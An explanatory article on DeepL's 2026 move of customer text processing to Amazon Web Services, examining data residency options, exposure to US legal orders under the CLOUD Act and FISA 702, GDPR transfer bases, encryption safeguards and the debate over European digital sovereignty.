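The EEA consists of the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, and the GDPR applies throughout it. The distinction between the EEA and the EU matters because DeepL has used servers in Iceland. Sources differ on its other server locations. Herbig (2026), in *DeepL: German translation service now relies on AWS*, names Germany, a March 2026 copy of DeepL's Trust Center lists Sweden, and DeepL's older security page listed Finland.

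On its standard terms, DeepL no longer offers any of the benefits that von dem Bussche listed.

### What changed, and for whom

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and storage, became a sub-processor for DeepL's new and renewed contracts on 1 January 2026 and for existing customers on 20 May. DeepL informed the existing customers by email and, Herbig reports, treated anyone who did not object as having agreed.

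Customers who objected to the move could stay on DeepL's own servers only until their billing period ended, and no later than 31 December 2026. Projekt 29, a German data protection consultancy, told its readers that objecting by the 19 May deadline in effect meant cancelling.

By default, DeepL may now process a paying customer's text in any of its regions: Stockholm, Oregon or Tokyo. In Stockholm it combines Amazon's servers with its own, and in the other two it uses only Amazon's. In *Whitepaper zu Sicherheit und Datenresidenz*, the German edition of its white paper, DeepL reserves the right to process EU customers' data in all its regions unless they have bought data residency. A request from Stuttgart may usually go to Stockholm because a closer server responds faster, but without data residency the customer has no guarantee that it will.

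According to the Trust Center copy, free translator users were to stay on DeepL's own servers. If an employee pasted the supply contract into the free version, it would not go to Amazon, but DeepL could train on it. In DeepL Pro, the contract might be sent to Oregon, but DeepL promises not to train on it.

Data residency restores the geographical limit. According to DeepL, the Enterprise plan includes it, and customers on the Team, Business and API for Business plans can buy it as an add-on through the sales team, but not on the website. An organisation can choose only one region and must buy the add-on for every subscription it wants to cover. Account and billing details remain in a central system, and some logging may take place outside the chosen region, though DeepL says these logs contain no customer text.

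It is less clear where DeepL Agent's data is kept. In a notice about the product's security certificate, DeepL says all customer data stays in EU regions. On the same page, its notice about the move to Amazon lists the Agent's service history among the content that may go to any region. A business that uses the Agent on confidential files should ask DeepL to confirm in writing where its data may go.

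ConductAtlas's summary of the September 2026 revision to DeepL's privacy policy lists no change of location, but with the storage features in that revision, Amazon's servers may hold more of customers' text.

### Why DeepL chose Amazon

DeepL gave speed as its main reason for the move. Live voice translation has to happen with very little delay, and sending a conversation in Tokyo to a server in Sweden adds to that delay. The company also wanted extra capacity when demand peaks in different time zones, and to offer customers outside Europe processing in their own region.

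These are good reasons for opening sites in Oregon and Tokyo, but they explain less well why a German contract may be processed there. Shared capacity is part of the reason, since American machines are less busy during the European morning. However, a supplier can use distant servers only for customers who agree to it and keep everyone else's text in Europe. DeepL instead allows processing outside Europe by default and offers European processing as an extra.

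Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, add commercial reasons. Building data centres would have put DeepL heavily in debt when, by their account, it was planning to go public. Amazon also runs an online marketplace where large companies buy software, and a listing there helps DeepL compete with Google. They conclude that no European provider could have offered what DeepL needed, and that critics mistake a structural problem for a moral choice.

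Richard Van Anholt, a cofounder of the Dutch company GLBNXT, disagrees in part. He told Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders that OVH in France and Hetzner in Germany have the necessary scale, but that a company like DeepL would need more developers and money to use them. GLBNXT helps customers run AI on European infrastructure, so he has an interest in saying this is possible. His account and DeepL's are compatible if European suppliers could have served European customers at a higher cost. Those suppliers would not have helped much with conversations far from Europe, such as in Tokyo.

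### How a US order could reach a German contract

Amazon is an American company, and US law can reach what it holds abroad. For the machine maker's contract, the legal risk arises as follows:

1. DeepL processes the contract, or stores parts of it, on Amazon's servers in Stockholm.
2. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets US authorities demand data that a company under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, wherever the server stands. For the content of a file, investigators generally need a judge's warrant in a criminal case.
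3. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies, without a separate warrant for each person.
4. Amazon can contest an order, but it has to comply if it loses. A secrecy order may prevent it from telling DeepL.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is not in itself a sufficient reason to disclose personal data, so a court outside the EU could order Amazon to hand over data that EU law forbids it to release.

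Projekt 29 concludes that who has legal access to data matters more than where the server is. The consultancy sells advice on such problems, but DeepL's own lawyers accept the basic point, since they list the CLOUD Act as a remaining risk. The conclusion is right about US orders, though location still matters, because text in Oregon is on American soil and keeping it in Europe at least gives European courts and regulators a say.

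Moving personal data out of the EEA also needs a legal basis. For transfers to the United States, DeepL relies on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, under which the European Commission treats certified American companies, including Amazon, as offering adequate protection. As a second basis, DeepL and Amazon use standard contractual clauses, a model contract that the Commission publishes.

The Framework may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Framework's two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, largely because of US surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the Framework, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the appeal when Herbig wrote in May 2026.

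If Latombe wins, the machine maker will have a compliance problem, because DeepL will have to rely on the contractual clauses and show that they protect the people named in the contract. The machine maker's trade secrets will be no more exposed than before, because the Framework makes a transfer lawful but does not prevent a US order for the data, and it does not cover commercial information such as the price of a gearbox.

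For an ordinary supply contract, the practical risk is probably small. US investigators would need a reason to want the contract, and if the machine maker uses an American email service, they could look for it there first. A defence supplier, or a company suspected of breaking US sanctions, has more reason to worry.

### The safeguards in DeepL's transfer assessment

A company has to weigh the receiving country's laws against its own safeguards before relying on contractual clauses to transfer data. DeepL's *Transfer Impact Assessment* (February 2026) is marked confidential but is available on a Swiss law firm's website. In it, the company admits that US authorities could demand data from Amazon, but considers this risk "substantially mitigated" by encryption, hardware isolation, rapid deletion and promises to fight orders.

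Encryption works best for stored text. DeepL encrypts glossaries and saved translations with its own keys, and Amazon encrypts the underlying storage with different ones. In Europe, DeepL keeps its keys in its own data centres. If Amazon had to hand over a customer's saved translations stored in Stockholm, it could supply only text that it cannot read.

In Oregon and Tokyo, however, DeepL stores its keys on Amazon's infrastructure, so the separation is weaker. BYOK also relies on a key in the customer's Amazon account, even in Europe. A business that chooses BYOK to rely less on DeepL may end up relying more on Amazon. DeepL's assessment mentions an option to hold keys outside Amazon's cloud, and such a business should ask whether that option works with BYOK.

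Encryption protects a text less well during translation because DeepL has to decrypt it, and some of the translation models now run on Amazon's machines. The German advisory firm PSP notes in *Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch EU-Tochtergesellschaften von US-Anbietern kritisch* that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered this case in its recommendations on data transfers. The Board could not think of an effective technical safeguard where the foreign state's powers of access are excessive.

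DeepL's assessment cites those same recommendations as its method. The Board's view does not make the arrangement unlawful while the Framework is in force, but DeepL would have to address that view if the Court of Justice struck the Framework down.

DeepL relies on hardware isolation to protect text while it is being translated. Amazon's Nitro system separates customers' programs from Amazon's staff, and DeepL says this makes remote access "technically infeasible". Elsewhere in the assessment, though, DeepL gives possible remote access by Amazon's American staff as a reason to treat the arrangement as a transfer. The isolation may well stop a curious engineer, but it is harder to say what would happen if a court ordered Amazon to change the system, because Amazon designs and maintains the hardware.

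Deletion protects pasted text better. If the contract is in memory for only milliseconds, an authority cannot obtain it by ordering the release of stored records and would have to arrange to intercept it in advance. Deletion does not protect the clauses that the machine maker keeps in a translation memory.

**The duty to contest orders** delays disclosure. Amazon promises to redirect requests to the customer where it can and to challenge those that conflict with EU law. Amazon or DeepL must also seek an injunction while a court considers the order. If every challenge fails, they will disclose the minimum the law requires.

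A more basic weakness of the assessment is that it describes a service many customers do not get. In the assessment, DeepL processes text in Frankfurt, and technical restrictions keep data in the EU. But DeepL's standard terms allow processing in Oregon and Tokyo, and its white paper lists Stockholm as the European site. DeepL says a change of processing location should trigger a new assessment. A customer without data residency should ask for one that covers Europe, Oregon and Tokyo.

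DeepL also advises customers to train their staff not to enter health data or other sensitive personal data. Many suppliers would give the same cautious advice, but it is hard to reconcile with DeepL's advertising of HIPAA compliance to hospitals and Kutyłowski's remark to Atomico that healthcare companies trust DeepL. A hospital that follows the advice could not use DeepL to translate a patient's discharge letter.

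### One contract under three arrangements

DeepL still uses Amazon for customers who choose to keep their data in Europe. It calls Stockholm its "hybrid region" and divides translation work there between its own servers and Amazon's, depending on the language pair and available capacity. Customers can choose the region, but not whose servers do the work. The table shows how this would affect the machine maker if it translated the supply contract and saved the result.

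| | Old Pro terms | 2026 default | 2026 with European residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | DeepL's data centres in the EEA | Stockholm, Oregon or Tokyo | Stockholm region |
| **Whose servers** | DeepL's | DeepL's and Amazon's in Europe; Amazon's elsewhere | DeepL's and Amazon's |
| **DeepL's keys to the saved text** | With DeepL | With DeepL in Europe; on Amazon's infrastructure elsewhere | With DeepL, unless the customer chooses BYOK |
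| **Exposure to US orders** | Low: no American company runs the servers | Highest: Amazon can receive an order, and the text may be in the United States | Lower: Amazon can receive an order, but cannot read the saved text without DeepL's keys |

The old terms still left some exposure, because DeepL sells to American customers and a US court might claim authority over a foreign company that does enough business there. But an investigator would have had to pursue a German company directly, probably with help from the German authorities. Under either of the new arrangements, the investigator can also try to get the data from Amazon.

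Whether Kutyłowski is right that data stays in DeepL's "sovereign environment" depends on what he means by "sovereign". DeepL's documents support him if he means that DeepL controls the software and, in Europe, the keys. But most people in this debate use the word to mean independence from suppliers that a foreign government can command, and in that sense he is wrong about any text that DeepL processes on Amazon's servers. Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders quote only the words "sovereign environment", so he may have explained himself more fully.

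Amazon sells a service intended to meet this objection. Its *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes a cloud located entirely in the EU and separate from Amazon's other regions. DeepL's papers name Stockholm and Frankfurt, which are ordinary Amazon regions, and do not mention this cloud.

Amazon and its critics also disagree about how much the separate cloud would help. An Amazon spokesperson told Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders that nobody, including Amazon's employees, can access customers' data there, and that Amazon can answer legal requests only where it has the technical ability. Critics reply that the cloud's owner is still American. In March 2026, 25 European cloud companies, which compete with Amazon for the same customers, warned the European Commission against "sovereignty washing". They cited a Microsoft executive who told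 the French Senate in 2025 that the company could not guarantee to keep customers' data from US authorities.

A second risk of depending on Amazon is that a US government could restrict Europe's access to American clouds, and encryption cannot reduce that risk. DeepL is better placed than a company that rents all its computing capacity, because it still runs translation models in its own data centres. It is unclear whether these centres could handle all European demand, and DeepL's stated need for extra capacity suggests they might not have enough at busy times.

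### Whether sovereignty sells

Some customers were angry. One person who claimed to be a customer wrote online that they had chosen DeepL over American-controlled services only for its German infrastructure under German law, a reason that "no longer exists". Cristina Caffara told Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders that DeepL was "on the wrong side of history" while other European companies were leaving the big American clouds. She chairs EuroStack, which campaigns for independent European infrastructure, so her criticism was predictable. If she is right about the trend, DeepL gave up its advantage just as more buyers began to want it.

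Benjamin Erhardt, the Munich investor who sees sovereignty as a bonus after product quality, thought the move might hurt DeepL's "story" but was probably necessary. DeepL competes with large language models that already run on the American clouds, and he expects customers to buy whatever is better or cheaper unless tariffs or laws stop them. As a venture investor, he has reason to value fast growth over European suppliers. Paul Timmers, who researches digital sovereignty at KU Leuven, questions whether businesses that say they have no alternative to American technology have really looked for one.

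DeepL's published customer numbers are too imprecise to show whether it lost or gained several thousand customers. DeepL's *AWS Summit Hamburg*, a page for an Amazon event in May 2026, gives "over 200,000 organizations", and in December DeepL's home page still had "over 200,000 businesses". In April Kutyłowski told reporters that business was "doing great" but would not give figures.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. DeepL treated silence as agreement, so the count couldn't distinguish a customer who never opened the email from one who studied the new terms and was satisfied. Others may have stayed because they liked the translations, or because moving their glossaries to another supplier would take weeks.

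DeepL's behaviour suggests that it expects sovereignty to matter to some buyers but not most. On 20 May, the day the new terms took effect for existing customers, one of its managers, Sebastian Enderlein, was due to appear in the keynote at Amazon's Hamburg event. By December, DeepL's home page was promoting its listing on Amazon's marketplace alongside an article called "Building for Europe's sovereignty needs". The number of customers who pay extra for European residency would be much better evidence. But those customers would be paying for location and for keys kept in Europe, because DeepL no longer sells the full independence from American suppliers it once advertised.
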